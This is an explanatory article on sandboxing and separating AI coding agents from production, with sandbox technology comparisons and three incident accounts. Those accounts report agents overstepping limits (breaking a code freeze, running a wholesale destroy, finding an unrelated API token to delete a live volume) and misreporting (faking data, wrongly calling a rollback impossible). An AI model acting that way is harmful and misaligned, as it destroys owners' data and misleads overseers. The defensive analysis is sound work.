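# Isolated testing environments for AI coding agents: separation from production and fidelity to it

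## What a test environment for a coding agent has to do

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands and calling tools in a loop, with little or no human approval of each step. It can read a codebase, edit files, run tests, change a database, and start or delete servers in the cloud. Production means the live systems and data that users depend on. A test environment is a place where an agent can work without touching production.

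A test environment for a coding agent has to contain the effects of the agent's mistakes and resemble production closely enough that the mistakes worth knowing about happen there. Test environments are much older than agents, and most of the practice around them has carried over to agents.

### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text, and a surrounding program called the harness turns that text into action. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's equivalent works. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call or a message for the user. If it requests a tool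 call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message instead.

So the model never touches the machine itself. In the setup that OpenAI's *Local shell* documents, OpenAI's service returns only instructions, and the customer's own computer executes them. OpenAI therefore advises customers to sandbox execution or to check commands against strict lists first. (OpenAI can also run the loop on its own side, with tools that it hosts.)

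Suppose a user asks for a new column in a table of customers. The model might return this shell command, a line of text of the kind that a programmer would type into a terminal:

`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text"`

The harness passes the command to a shell, which looks up the variable `DATABASE_URL` in its settings and finds an address, a user name and a password. The database client, `psql`, connects to that address and sends the quoted statement. The database alters the table if this user has permission to do so. The command doesn't name an environment, so the same model output can change a scratch database on a laptop or the production database, depending on the value of `DATABASE_URL`.

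Cloud calls work in much the same way. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a study of agents that investigate cloud systems, gives each agent credentials and the cloud provider's command-line program. The provider's service checks what the credentials permit and then acts. The study used read-only credentials, so its agents could inspect the systems but not change them. With write permission, an agent could delete servers the same way. Some tools bypass the shell, as when a separate program offers the model a function such as "run this query". Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox does not cover such outside tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

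The damage an agent can do depends on the access its commands have. By default that access is broad, and Anthropic tells users that the agent can do whatever they can do from the command line. Engineers use the term blast radius for everything that one mistaken action could damage, given that access. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that blast radius follows from effective capabilities, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of them. A sandbox removes some by limiting which files, networks, credentials and services the code inside it can reach. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) add in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that this boundary makes failures easier to diagnose and roll back.

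### Separation before agents

Human programmers also make destructive mistakes, such as deleting the wrong table. Well before language models could write code, teams had settled on moving each change through a series of environments. A programmer writes the change in development, usually on their own machine. It then goes to staging, a copy of the system that should resemble production, where the team rehearses the installation and measures performance under load, and finally to production. Larger organisations add more stages in between, and the names vary.

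*Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008), the Georgia Technology Authority's standard for state agencies, explains that production needs a stable and controlled environment, and that keeping developers and their tests away from it reduces the risk of "inadvertent or unauthorized modifications".

American federal guidance has a similar rule in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under one entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, organisations analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the real one. Test activity must not affect operations, and operational information must not enter the test environment by accident. Georgia Technology Authority's *Test Environment* calls for an environment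 that is secure and representative of planned operations, including in data quality and workloads.

It is not obvious how to meet all these requirements at once, because data as messy as production's mostly comes from production. Teams got by, partly because people usually knew when they had crossed from one environment into another.

### What changes when the worker is an agent

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, the period between a user's message and the agent's reply. A harness can ask for approval before every command, but someone who approves two hundred commands in an afternoon probably isn't reading most of them. Recent versions of Claude Code default to a mode in which, according to Anthropic, an automatic classifier reviews most actions instead of the user.

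A coding agent also keeps going when something blocks it. The error message is added to the next prompt so that the model can take it into account and try again. This is most of what makes agents useful, since most errors in programming deserve another attempt. But a "permission denied" error reaches the model in the same way as an error about a missing comma, and a model that treats both as obstacles may look for another password or try a more drastic command. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how safely agents operate inside software projects, devotes a class of tasks to this problem. In these tasks, the request is reasonable and nobody has planted a trap, but some of the ways to reach the goal are reckless, such as resetting an entire database when a targeted change would do.

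The agent may not know whether it is working in a test environment or in production. In Bolin's example, the message that describes the local environment to the model gives the working directory and the name of the shell, but not whether the connected database is live. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* observes that general-purpose coding agents also keep no model of the environment between questions and rebuild what they need from their tools. A README file or a configuration setting often contains clues. Hu and colleagues test whether models look for them, because the same database reset can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. A user can tell the agent which environment it is in, but Anthropic warns that the harness can lose detailed early instructions when it compresses a long session into a summary.

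Damage is harder to undo outside the agent's own folder. Claude Code snapshots each file before editing it, but it can't do this for databases, outside services or deployments. Agents have deleted production data while working on other tasks, so a test environment cannot rely on the agent to stay inside it.

### Containment and fidelity

Containment is the degree to which an environment keeps the effects of an action inside it. Fidelity is the degree to which behaviour and failures in the test environment match those that would occur in production. One measure of fidelity is the detection rate, the share of faults that would cause harm in production that the test environment reveals.

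Fidelity and containment are separate properties, and a good score on one is weak evidence of the other. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats a sandbox as a bounded, instrumented experiment. A result has roughly this form: in sandbox S, under assumptions Λ, with interventions I and measurement procedure M, system U satisfies property P over the scenarios the tester ran. This supports a further claim D, about deployment, only as far as Λ justifies it. Fidelity and containment are two of the six kinds of assumption in Λ. The others concern coverage (which events the test included), observability (what the monitors could miss), transfer (why the result should carry over) and governance (who reviews the evidence).

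A perfectly isolated sandbox protects production while a coding agent's change is being tested, but a clean run there may still provide no evidence that the change is safe to run in production.

Separation from production and fidelity to it conflict because the behaviour of software depends on what it can reach. Researchers who study malicious software encountered this problem two decades ago in their work with honeypots, closely monitored computers that they leave open to attack in order to watch what attackers do. Vrable, Ma and colleagues (2005), in *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm*, describe an "inherent tradeoff" between a honeypot's fidelity and the rigour of its containment. The strictest policy, blocking every outgoing packet, would prevent the handshake that opens an ordinary internet connection, so most attacks would never get far enough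 to observe. A looser policy that permits only replies still breaks address lookups and stops the malware from contacting its controllers for instructions.

One honeypot system reflects forbidden packets back into itself, where another virtual machine takes on the identity of the intended destination. Mocks do a similar job in software testing by imitating an outside service's interface without real effects. Their usefulness depends on how accurately they imitate the service.

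Using the same database version and table definitions as production makes a test environment more faithful to production without weakening containment. But fidelity and containment conflict when matching production requires something that is itself dangerous, such as real customer records or a working connection to a service that charges cards.

### A web shop and one migration

The owner of a hypothetical web shop with four million customer accounts wants to prevent duplicate accounts and asks an agent to write and test a migration, a scripted change to the structure of a database. The migration makes the email column unique, so that the database will refuse a second account with the same address.

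A migration that requires customer email addresses to be unique succeeds immediately in a sandbox with empty tables, but this test misses two problems in production. Production has nine years of data, including customers who checked out as guests and later registered with the same email, so the database rejects the change. Twenty made-up customers wouldn't reveal this either, because each was given a different address. Even if somebody removes the duplicates first, the database still has to check four million rows, and depending on the system and its settings, it may block new registrations until it finishes.

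It also doesn't show what an agent would do after finding the duplicates. The agent could stop and ask, or merge the accounts. It could also delete all but the newest account for each address, perhaps along with the order histories, and report that the migration now passes. The owner can discover that behavior in a sandbox only if the sandbox contains duplicates.

If the sandbox has a full copy of production data, a migration that would fail in production also fails in the sandbox, and on similar hardware it takes about as long to run. But the copy also puts customers' names, home addresses and purchases in a place where a language model runs commands that nobody has reviewed. If the sandbox has open internet access, one of those commands can send the whole table elsewhere. Even without internet access, the harness puts tool output into the next prompt, so any row that the agent prints goes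 to whichever company hosts the model. The copy may also include a settings table with the live key for the payment provider, or a queue of unsent order emails that could go out to real people as soon as somebody starts the mail program in the sandbox.

NIST's catalogue also covers this. The entry, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, requires organisations to approve, document and control any live data in such environments, and to protect the environment at the same level as the data. Following it would give the shop's sandbox the same guards as production, though much of the appeal of a sandbox was that it didn't need them.

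### What two environments can share

All of this supposes that the sandbox really is a separate place. An environment is production-adjacent if it is separate from production in name but shares something with it that lets an action on one side reach the other. The things they can share are mostly mundane:

- Credentials. A password or access key in the test environment also works in production. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes development environments that held credentials able to reach production databases. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs.
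- Network. Traffic that leaves an environment, its egress, can arrive at production's servers. A route without a password may be harmless, but then the password is the only barrier left.
- Storage. Both environments use the same disk, file store or database server. If the web shop keeps `shop_test` and `shop_live` on one server, a wrong name in one command is enough.
- Cloud account. Providers group resources into accounts and attach permissions to them. An administrator of an account that holds both environments can delete either.
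- Infrastructure records. Some tools create and remove servers by comparing a written plan with a stored record of what exists. If the record in the agent's folder lists production's servers, an order to remove "everything" includes them.
- Build pipeline. This is the automated system that turns approved code into running software. An agent that can push code into it may change production without ever connecting to production.

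A draft of NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (2025) covers much of this list in a single task, which is to separate and protect each environment. Its examples include segmenting networks, tightly limiting connections into and out of each environment, minimising the use of production services from non-production environments, and regularly auditing the trust relationships between environments. NIST also advises organisations to minimise direct human access to build services. An agent that runs under a developer's login has that developer's access, so this advice should apply to the agent too.

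Some sharing between staging and production is deliberate. If staging receives its releases through production's own pipeline, each release to staging also tests that pipeline, which a separate one would not do. The risk depends on what the shared resource allows. Suppose the web shop's staging database has its own server, password and network, and a script refills it every night from production's backups. If the key that reads those backups can also delete them, staging is production-adjacent, and an agent clearing disk space there could destroy the shop's means of recovery with one command.

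## How agents working outside production deleted production data

The web shop example is invented, but people have lost real data in much the same way. Three such incidents became public between July 2025 and April 2026. In each, a coding agent deleted live data while working on something else. The owner had not asked for the deletion and had assumed that something kept the agent's work separate from production.

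### SaaStr: one database for development and live use

On Replit's platform, a user describes an app in plain language, an agent writes it, and Replit runs it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than a hundred hours building an app there in July 2025 and posted about it daily. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, serious problems began on the eighth day, 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

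Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. The agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's later count. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the loss to 18 July, which fits SaaStr's count of nine days.

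Most software teams enforce a freeze technically, for example by withdrawing permission to merge code or switching off the release pipeline. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr maintains that Replit's architecture made a real one impossible to enforce. The platform also had no mode for planning without acting, so the agent could still write to the database whenever Lemkin asked it a question during the freeze.

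Replit apps at the time also used a single database for both development and live customers, which SaaStr had never imagined. An agent could therefore be right that it was working in development and still be connected to live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported on 18 July that the rollback had worked. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverts database changes.

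SaaStr describes the agent's false answer as deception. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. That seems enough to explain the false answer, since a model without the relevant page will usually answer anyway. SaaStr thinks it nearly lost the data because of the answer.

### DataTalks.Club: the wrong record of what exists

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes how he lost the course platform he managed for DataTalks.Club, which runs data courses. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Claude Code was running the commands.

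Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that compares a written plan with a state file, its stored record of what exists. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to make the cloud match the written plan, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` removes the resources listed in the state file.

He already had a Terraform setup for the course platform, and he added the new site to it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it.

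Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of any existing resources, and `terraform apply` began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line program, and he wanted only those deleted.

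While the agent worked on this, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent soon said it could not continue as before and would run `terraform destroy`, which it described as cleaner and simpler because Terraform had created the resources. That seemed logical to him, so he let the command run.

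With the new state file, the command should have removed little more than the duplicates. Terraform was using the old one, so the command removed the course platform's database, private network, servers and load balancers. The command's text would have been the same either way, so Grigorev would have had to check which state file Terraform was using to see the danger. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation.

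The automated snapshots disappeared along with the database. Amazon's event log showed that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but Grigorev couldn't open it. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff confirmed that the request was to delete everything, but they found a snapshot that his console did not show. They restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

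### PocketOS: a token made for something else

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data while working on a routine task in staging.

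The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed authorisation, so it searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including `volumeDelete`. The agent sent a single request with the token and a volume ID. The volume belonged to production, and the deletion took nine seconds.

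The deletion request did not name an environment. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company's API treated the request like one from any deployment script and ran the deletion because the token was valid. It is unclear why the agent used that ID. Staging and production may have shared the volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong one, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says which happened.

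Crane stresses that the agent had explicit safety rules. One of them, as the agent later quoted it, forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command, so a model could have followed this rule to the letter and still deleted the volume. A broader rule, never to guess, did apply, and the agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

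According to Crane, deleting the volume also deleted the backups, because Railway stores them in the same volume, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from his clients, who had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

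Earlier accounts of the PocketOS deletion report more data loss than later ones. Crane's Saturday article describes a restored database with "significant data gaps". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, also lists "significant data loss". But Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back, and that the backups had only looked unavailable in Railway's interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane has also confirmed that Railway restored the data, so the permanent loss was probably small or nil.

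Recovery was quick once it began. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data back within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gives the same figure, counted from when the two connected. But Crane had posted publicly to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and his article went out more than 30 hours after it. Much of the outage seems to have been spent trying to get the right person's attention.

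The sources also disagree about the date. Crane places the deletion on the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday the 25th. Crane's date fits better, because his clients were already missing their records on Saturday morning. Leib may have counted from the day of the post.

### What joined the environments

| | SaaStr, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
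|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner relied on | A separate database for development, and a code freeze | The difference between new duplicates and existing resources | A staging environment, and a token meant for web domains |
| What joined the agent's work to production | Development and live use shared one database | One Terraform setup covered both projects, and the old state file listed the live platform | The token worked on production, and the agent could read it |
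| What the agent had been told | Change nothing without permission | Delete only the duplicates | Do a routine staging task, never guess, run no destructive git commands unasked |
| What saved the data | A rollback that the agent had described as impossible | A snapshot that only AWS staff could see | Backups that Railway still held |

All three agents had instructions that, on any sensible reading, ruled out what they did. These instructions went into the same prompt as everything else, and no other part of the system checked the agents' commands against them. SaaStr's freeze is the clearest example. Fortune describes it as a protective measure to prevent changes to production, and Lemkin intended it as one, but the database would have handled the agent's commands the same way if he had never declared it.

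Two of the agents also switched methods when their first attempt failed. Grigorev's agent went from deleting single resources to destroying everything on record, and Crane's responded to a credential problem by deleting a disk. This makes it hard to predict which credentials an agent will use. In the PocketOS case, the token was irrelevant until the agent got stuck.

At some point each owner had reason to think that the data was gone for good. Grigorev and Crane had backups, but the operation that deleted each database also made its backups inaccessible. Jarmak describes a database incident as having primary and recovery data inside one reachable "failure domain", and recommends putting the recovery path outside it. AWS and Railway turned out to have surviving copies, but neither owner could have planned on them, because Grigorev did not know that AWS had one, and more than 30 hours after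 the deletion Crane was still waiting for Railway to say whether it could recover anything.

In the DataTalks.Club case, Grigorev had given the agent access to the live account from the start and relied on the agent to tell new resources from old ones, whereas in the other two cases a test environment failed. He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and is considering separate AWS accounts for the development and production versions of the new site.

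### The dispute over blame

Grigorev blames himself for the loss, writing that he relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested by restoring them. In the SaaStr case, most of the blame fell on Replit, partly because the company accepted it. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit then began giving apps separate development and production databases. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" about the shared database but does not answer. Lemkin concluded, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, that users need to be completely sure what data an agent can touch.

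The PocketOS dispute was much angrier. Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work. He blames Railway even more, for an API that deleted a production volume without confirmation, tokens with no limits, and backups kept in the same place as the data. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's delayed deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

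Other commentators criticized Crane. *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026) quotes a popular reply on X that called his post an indictment of AI and "also 100% this guy's fault", and says the reply is harsh but not entirely wrong. *Bad Vibes* (Alvim, 2026) accuses Crane of shifting responsibility for his own decisions onto autocomplete software.

The critics have a point, because PocketOS left a powerful token in a file that an agent could read. It also had no recent backup elsewhere, although Railway had warned in its documentation (in a place Crane considers obscure) that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But Crane's complaint about the token also has merit. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. He also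 concedes that the API lacked the dashboard's undo period for deletions.

PocketOS and Railway share responsibility for what happened. PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token away from the agent. Railway could have made the deletion reversible, a change it made within days of the incident. Either step alone would have been enough to avoid permanent data loss, so each side could convincingly accuse the other of negligence.

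Alvim also objects to the idea that the agent "confessed", and compares its statement to what a beetle produces by walking across a keyboard. That comparison goes too far, because the statement depends on what happened. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote one from whatever its prompt contained, presumably including the rules and at least part of the earlier commands. It can be accurate about those, and Crane checked the quoted rules against Cursor's documentation and his own project files. But the model may have composed the reason it gave, "I guessed", only when he asked for one. The same caution applies to SaaStr's agent, which said it had panicked. Logs and token permissions are much better evidence of what connected two environments than anything the agent writes afterwards.

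Crane and his critics disagree more about who is to blame than about the remedy. He argues that instructions in a system prompt are only advisory, and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits. People who think of an agent as autocomplete should also support enforcing them there.

### Routes and rates

Even one incident like these is good evidence that a route from development to production exists. In the PocketOS case, an agent went looking for a token and found one in an unrelated file, so stray tokens can't reasonably be assumed harmless.

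The public cases are poor evidence of how often agents working outside production delete production data. Suppose agents make *N* runs that could reach production, each run destroys live data with probability *p*, and a fraction *r* of these losses becomes public. The expected number of public cases is *N* × *p* × *r*. If there are three public cases, *N* is 100 million and *r* is one in a hundred, then *p* is about three in a million. If *N* is instead one million and *r* is one in a thousand, *p* is about three in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher. These values of *N* and *r* are made up because nobody has published real ones, and runs in which nothing goes wrong leave no public trace.

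Three isn't a complete count either. The programmer Herb Sutter regularly hears from people across companies and industries about agents that deleted production data, escaped a sandbox or acted after someone had told them not to. In *Poll*, he responded to the PocketOS story by asking readers what they had seen. That is a sensible way to collect examples, but people with a disaster to report are more likely to answer than people whose agents caused no problems.

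Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be publicised than others. Lemkin was already posting daily to an audience, and Crane's article drew millions of views, whereas a bank employee who loses a table has good reasons to keep quiet. The good outcomes may not be typical either. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a report of an agent that wiped a finished season, so the show could not air. The number of articles about an incident adds little evidence, because most of them repeat the same few posts. Most of the press coverage of SaaStr, for example, goes back to Lemkin.

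The first-hand accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers before he published. Railway was about to promote a product called Guardrails, and Abdelwahab's explanation of the incident also showcases the company's safety features. These interests don't make the accounts false, and there is little reason to doubt them where the two sides agree, as they do on the token and the single API call. It is riskier to rely on one side alone for what the other knew or should have known.

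The cases also cannot show that agents are more dangerous than people. Human programmers delete production databases too, and a comparison would need the number of losses per task for both. Jarmak argues that teams can adopt engineering controls before they have evidence of how common the problem is, and this must be right for controls that take little work. A team does not need to know the rate of loss before it moves a production token out of an agent's reach. The rate starts to matter when a control takes a lot of work, such as having a person approve every command.

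A single incident also can't show which change would have been enough to prevent the deletion. Without the token in that file, Crane's agent might have stopped and asked for help, or it might have found another token. Finding out would require running the same task repeatedly, with and without the token, in an environment where the volume is expendable.

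## Confining the agent's commands, files and network

An execution boundary enforces limits in the operating system or hardware rather than through instructions in a prompt, so the limits apply to any command the model writes.

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read a file, start another program or open a network connection. These requests are called system calls. The lightest sandboxes use the machine's ordinary kernel to handle the agent's system calls under extra rules, while the heaviest run the agent's commands on a separate kernel.

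### Rules on a single process

On Linux, a process can use Landlock to give up access to files and network ports, and seccomp to block system calls by type. The launcher bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the disk and can cut it off from the network. The equivalent on macOS is Seatbelt. With all of these, the process still runs on the user's machine and kernel, and most setups let it read much of the disk.

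These rules add little overhead, but fixed rules suit agents poorly because someone has to write them before the agent decides what to run. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of `npm install`, which needs the network to download JavaScript packages. The tests that run after it should not keep that access.

Sandlock therefore splits the policy in two. It loads rules that can be settled in advance, such as which folders a program may write to, into the kernel through Landlock and seccomp before the program starts. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles the rest. When the program tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against a list of allowed hosts, and uses that copy to open the connection, so the program can't change the address after the check. The supervisor can also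 withdraw network access when the test program starts. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule safely, it refuses the call.

On an ordinary workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command. The same command took about 44 times as long in a Docker container. A Redis database ran as fast under Sandlock as without it. The supervisor added about 35 microseconds to each network round trip, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. Sandlock also passed all ten checks of whether it allowed and denied what it should. But Wang and Zheng wrote the checks themselves, and passing them is little evidence that Sandlock can contain a program trying to escape. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a virtual machine for hostile code on shared servers.

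### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

A container gives a group of processes its own files, process list and network. It starts from an image, a stored bundle of software. If production also runs in containers, the agent can work in the same image, which improves fidelity because the library versions match. But *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them.

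gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. That hardly matters for agents that spend most of their time waiting half a second to three seconds for a model. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads thousands of files, so it would probably suffer more. Wang and Zheng add that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor may not reproduce. A test that passes under gVisor also hasn't run on production's kernel, unless production uses gVisor too.

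A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. To reach the host, code inside it would have to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the machine and imitates its few devices. *Tracekit Box* gives every job its own microVM, using a monitor called Firecracker, which boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

| Boundary | What the commands get of their own | What they still share with the host | Start-up time |
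|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | A list of permitted files, ports and system calls | The kernel, and any files that the rules leave visible | About 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| Container | Files, processes and network | The kernel | About 300 ms (Docker) |
| User-space kernel | The same, plus a kernel that runs as a program | The real kernel, behind that program | About 200 ms (gVisor) |
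| MicroVM | A full kernel and virtual devices | The hardware, and any folders the user mounts | About 100 ms (Firecracker) |

The startup times come from Wang and Zheng, who benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rough. Startup time matters most if every command gets a fresh sandbox. At 300 milliseconds each, fifty commands a minute would spend 15 seconds on startup. An agent that keeps one container or virtual machine for the whole session starts it only once, so the choice can depend on other factors.

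*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Macs that is meant to feel like the user's own machine. Typing `sk` in a project folder starts a microVM with the folder mounted inside, and Claude Code runs there. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, the user must approve the request outside the sandbox. A small proxy on the Mac adds Claude's login to outgoing requests, so the login is not kept in the microVM. A `save` command keeps installed packages for later sessions.

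Some of this convenience weakens the isolation. The mounted folder is the user's real one, so the agent could destroy anything in it, a risk Prasakis lists as accepted. When a program inside SideKernel starts listening on a port, SideKernel makes that port reachable from the Mac. This lets the user try out a web app, but a malicious program could use the same feature. SideKernel runs Linux, so it can't test Mac software. Prasakis compared it with four rivals on 23 capabilities, and it tied for first with Docker Sandboxes at 19. This is evidence only about features, because the developer chose and scored the tests and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

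### How many users run a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed users about what keeps them from using sandboxes. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents, and 26 of those (38%) were running them in a sandbox. Another 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one, including 21 who had never considered it. The 33 people who had used sandboxes complained mostly about chores, such as getting network ports to work (8 people), setting up tools and logins again (8) and sharing files (7).

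Prasakis recruited through professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech's online forums, and calls the survey informal. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real share to be lower. The share could also be too low, because seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was enough. If they had it switched on, they were using a sandbox, and the share rises to 33 of 68, or just under half. The 38% can't be taken as a rate for users in general, but it shows that plenty of technically able people run agents without a separate sandbox.

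### Holding file changes apart

Docker Sandboxes also mounts the real project folder. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent's changes appear on the host immediately. The sandbox therefore protects the rest of the disk but not the project, which may be what the user cares about most.

A copy-on-write workspace protects the project too. The agent sees the real files, but the sandbox stores the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the originals unchanged. In Sandlock, the supervisor intercepts each write and redirects it to an upper directory. When a program reads a file, the supervisor looks in that directory first and falls back on the original, so the agent sees its own changes. When the command ends, the user can commit the changes, discard them, or keep them for inspection.

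If the web shop's agent deletes a folder of old migrations to make a test pass, the owner sees the deletion in the preview and can discard it. Git could also restore the folder, but only if someone had committed it, and projects often keep local databases and settings files out of git.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes two related designs. DeltaBox saves only the difference between one state and the next and can roll back in under ten milliseconds, which makes it practical to save a checkpoint before every command. YoloFS builds staged changes into the file system. Its developers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval.

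Discarding the layer undoes only changes to files. If the agent deleted a row from a database on another server, the row stays deleted. Wang and Zheng suggest that Sandlock could hold back outgoing web requests until the user accepts the agent's work. That might work for notifications that need no reply, but most programs need the reply to a request before they can continue.

### No network, an allowlist or open access

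The strictest network policy is to give the sandbox no network access. A harness outside the sandbox can still reach the model, so the agent keeps working. If the harness runs inside, the boundary needs an exception for the model's address, which SideKernel makes when its network switch is off. Without a network, the agent can't install packages, so any it needs must already be there. The cloud version of Codex downloads dependencies in a setup phase, after which the agent works offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This doesn't help when the agent finds halfway through that it needs another library. Tests that call outside services also fail unless those services are mocked.

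The middle policy is an allowlist of hosts that the agent's commands may reach, enforced by a proxy. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no direct route to the network. Tools such as `curl` and `npm` read the proxy's address from their settings and send their requests there, and the proxy checks the host name against the list. `npm install` works once the package registry is on the list. Plain `ssh`, most database drivers and other tools that ignore the proxy settings can't connect, even to an allowed host. On Linux, a sandboxed command also can't directly reach a server outside the sandbox on the same machine, such as a test database in a container.

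This makes realistic database tests awkward. In the web shop, the `psql` command that adds a column would fail even against a scratch database that holds nothing worth protecting. Anthropic suggests running the script that needs the connection outside the sandbox and approving each run. The script then runs with the user's full access, and the agent may be able to edit it. This puts database work, which did the damage in all three incidents, outside the sandbox. A team can avoid this by putting the agent and the test database inside one container or microVM, so that their connection never crosses its boundary.

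Allowlists are also coarse. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it allows or blocks connections by host name alone. An agent allowed to download from github.com is therefore also allowed to upload there, and Anthropic warns that data can leak this way. Sandlock can apply finer rules, such as allowing downloads from one path but no uploads. For encrypted traffic, however, this requires the program to trust the sandbox's certificate, which is another difference from production.

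With open network access, packages install normally and tests can call real staging services, but the tests can also call production. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* lists open access as one of three modes for the company's cloud agents. OpenAI restricts network access when it runs Codex internally. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

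### What the products do by default

The defaults below come from the makers' documentation, including Cursor's *Terminal* and the firewall guide for Copilot by GitHub.

| Product | Sandbox | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on the user's machine | Off. The next two columns apply once the user turns it on | Project and temporary folders | No hosts at first. Each new one needs approval |
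| Codex, on the user's machine | On | Project and temporary folders | Off |
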